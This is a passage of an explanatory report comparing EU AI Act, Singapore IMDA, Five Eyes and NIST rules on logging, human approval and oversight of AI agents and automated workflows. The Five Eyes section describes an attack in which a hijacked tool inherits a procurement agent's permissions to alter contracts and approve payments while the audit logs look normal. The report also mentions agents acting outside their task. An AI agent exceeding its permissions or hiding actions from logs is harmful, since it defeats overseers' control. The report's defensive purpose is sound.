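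## What laws and official guidance ask for

By default, n8n deletes data from finished runs after 14 days. The invoice company could keep that setting under the EU's AI Act, because the Act's logging and human oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. If the company used the same tool to screen job applicants, it would have to keep the logs for at least six months once those duties take effect.

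### Which workflows are high-risk

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, an AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. According to the National Law Review's summary, that list includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

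Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so an ordinary invoice workflow is unlikely to be high-risk, whatever the size of the payments. The Act mainly protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and overpaying a supplier mostly harms the company itself.

Small additions could change the classification. If a model also evaluated a sole trader's creditworthiness, the workflow might count as credit assessment. The employment category covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so a model that scores the company's reviewers from the audit log could be high-risk even though the payment workflow isn't.

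Suppose the company's HR department builds a second workflow. A model scores each job application out of 100, a program rejects everyone below 60, and another model step writes the rejection letter. Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so this workflow would be high-risk.

Article 6 exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. A step that only files applications in the right folder might qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, which includes using personal data to predict how well someone will work. The scoring step therefore almost certainly wouldn't qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before the system goes into use.

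### Six months of logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor how the system operates. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

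The applicant workflow could therefore arguably satisfy Article 12 without storing what a recruiter saw on screen before rejecting an applicant, although an investigator would need that record.

Articles 19 and 26 set the retention period for logs. Article 19 applies to the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 26 applies to the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Each must keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

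With n8n's default settings, the applicant workflow's logs would fall more than five months short of the six-month minimum, and discarding successful runs would be worse. Even six months can be too short. Anthropic found its January break-in only after about seven months, and a rejected applicant's lawyer may take as long to ask for the records.

### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

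The article also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, since wrong recommendations misled even physicians trained in AI.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is again remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities. For the applicant workflow, a recruiter who monitors the scores and can overrule them might satisfy the article. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, separately restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, so automatically rejecting applicants who score below 60 points would still be risky.

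Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who can see that a score is wrong but needs a manager's permission to change it would probably lack the necessary authority.

### When the duties apply

EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, lists the Act as in force, but many of its duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't change the text of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26.

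| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Already | Staff training measures under Article 4, for every AI system used at work |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as screening applicants |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, including older ones |

For systems outside the public sector that are already in use on the relevant date, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant workflow that goes live in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years if nobody changes it much.

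But workflows in a visual builder rarely stay unchanged for that long. Adding an automatic rejection step would probably be a significant change, and replacing the scoring model or installing an n8n update that alters which branches run might be too. The regulation doesn't settle these cases, and a company that wants to rely on the concession should keep a version history that shows what it changed.

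Once the duties apply, a deployer that breaks them can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### The invoice company's remaining duties

Article 4 still applies to the invoice company. Since the 2026 amendment, the company must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, taking into account their experience and how the system is used, but it does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short course for the finance manager on how the extraction step fails would be a sensible way to comply, though it is unlikely to stop wrong payments on its own.

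Accounting and tax laws generally require companies to keep invoices and payment records for years, whether a clerk or a model read them, but the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. A company therefore can't choose one retention period for the whole log. It may have to keep an invoice and its payment entry for years but delete a copied email about a sole trader's illness much sooner.

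### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is more specific about approval than the AI Act. IMDA launched the framework in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

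IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforcing those limits with access controls instead of prompt instructions. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under this rule, a clerk who can approve payments of up to 5,000 euros could not build a workflow that pays 42,000.

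The framework calls for human approval before high-stakes actions, before irreversible ones such as making payments and sending communications, and when an agent behaves unusually, for instance by opening a database outside its task. It also describes a looser arrangement in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount, which leaves room for the kind of limit that the cost rule produces. Without such a limit, a literal reading would require a person to approve every invoice and payment notice.

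IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk, without long logs or raw data. A short request to approve an invoice would follow this advice, and attaching the original document would still let the manager catch a misread amount. IMDA also suggests adding useful details such as a confidence score, which seems doubtful advice because models' reported confidence can far exceed their success rate. For high-risk actions, it suggests asking reviewers to justify their decision in writing.

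To measure automation bias, the framework also recommends regularly auditing human oversight and monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how fast they respond. It lists logging of actions, decisions and interactions among an agent's core components. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA advises making every logged action attributable and not leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods.

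One of its case studies shows how a company might apply this. Dayos, which sells AI automation, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic.

| Share of requests | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | The agent, with the user confirming and a reviewer auditing a selection every two weeks |
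| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | An engineer, who approves the agent's proposed fix |
| 10% | Security changes | People only; the agent does not touch these |

Dayos reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case shows that the sorting is workable but not that it is accurate.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is the most cautious of these documents. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

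An agent that can pay suppliers on its own would be hard to reconcile with that advice. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a procurement agent has wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks normal because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's identity.

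The fixed invoice workflow follows the official guidance more closely if its models only read documents and draft letters, and a separate service makes payments after approval. For high-impact actions, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend issuing credentials only when needed. They also recommend that software check permissions at every request. If it checks only at start-up, a permission can remain in place after circumstances have changed.

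The guidance calls for designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide when a person must approve an action. It recommends human approval before high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, and classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It accepts approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but this is weaker protection than it sounds, since even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

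The logging advice covers much more than Article 12. The agencies want records of prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, as well as any change in an agent's permissions. Agents should have no write access to the logs, and a person should approve any request to delete entries before it is carried out. The agencies acknowledge that such logs become huge and repetitive, and recommend storage-efficient methods, but don't name a retention period.

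None of this is binding in itself. According to the document, its content is general and should not be treated as legal advice. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the main points for individuals, advising them to have a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

### NIST's work on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on standards for AI agents after many companies had already started using them. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST started a programme in February on how agents work together, identify themselves and stay secure.

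A related NIST project, which was open for public comment until April 2, concerns the identity and permissions of agents. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it may lead to a demonstration of how companies can apply existing access standards to agents that use databases and other services. Both efforts are plans for developing guidance, and neither sets rules for approval gates or audit logs. Pillsbury says NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence regulators' expectations and purchasing requirements.

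### The documents compared

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Singapore framework | Five Eyes guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | People must be able to overrule and stop the system; two must confirm a remote biometric match | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Before high-impact actions |
| Reviewer competence | Competence, training, authority and support | Training for effective oversight, and audits of how well it works | General AI training for the organisation |
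| Log content | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | Actions, decisions and interactions | Also prompts, tool calls, reasoning and permission changes |
| Retention | At least six months | No legal minimum | No period given |
| Legal force | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Voluntary | Advisory |

The Singapore and Five Eyes documents agree on most of the design: narrow access, approval before actions that are hard to undo, and an identity for each agent. The AI Act focuses less on individual actions and more on the people responsible for oversight. A company that followed only the Act could give its reviewers training and authority but still have them review letters after they were sent. If it followed only the Five Eyes guidance, it could require approval at the right point but give the reviewer 32 seconds for each request.

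### How much attention is enough

The Act asks for effective oversight and IMDA asks for meaningful oversight, but a company can't tell from either word how long a review should take or how many errors a reviewer should catch. IMDA's two measurements help only partly, because careful and careless reviewers can both have low override rates, and a slow response may only mean that the request sat unread. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch would measure the quality of review more directly.

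The European Commission may narrow the gap through guidelines. The Act already required it to write them for Articles 8 to 15, which include logging and oversight, and the 2026 amendment extended that requirement to Article 26. If the guidelines mention a test with known errors, companies will have a standard. Until then, two companies with catch rates of 14% and 70% could both describe their review as effective.

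### When a business user builds the workflow

A company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if only its own staff use it. A company whose HR employee assembles the applicant workflow from a public template may therefore be more than a deployer, even though n8n made the builder and another firm made the model. Article 25 also makes a company the provider if it changes the purpose of an existing system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

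Without writing any code, the employee may therefore have made the company responsible for technical documentation, a conformity assessment and a quality management system. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider of a converted system has to supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence to that effect in the provider's terms could leave the company to do this work without the provider's help.

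The Act assigns these duties to the company but doesn't specify who inside it should carry them out. IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among leaders, product teams, security teams and users. One of its case studies is PwC Singapore, where a use-case owner is accountable for responsible use of a report-drafting system, a risk team advises on controls, and a technical team handles model changes so that users don't have to.

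In a visual builder, one person may be a workflow's owner, developer, tester and only user. In that case, nobody is assigned to notice when the workflow becomes high-risk or to maintain it after that person leaves. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a written policy that defines who is accountable and who owns the risk. For the HR department, such a policy could require a named owner and a second person's review before the workflow processes its first real application.
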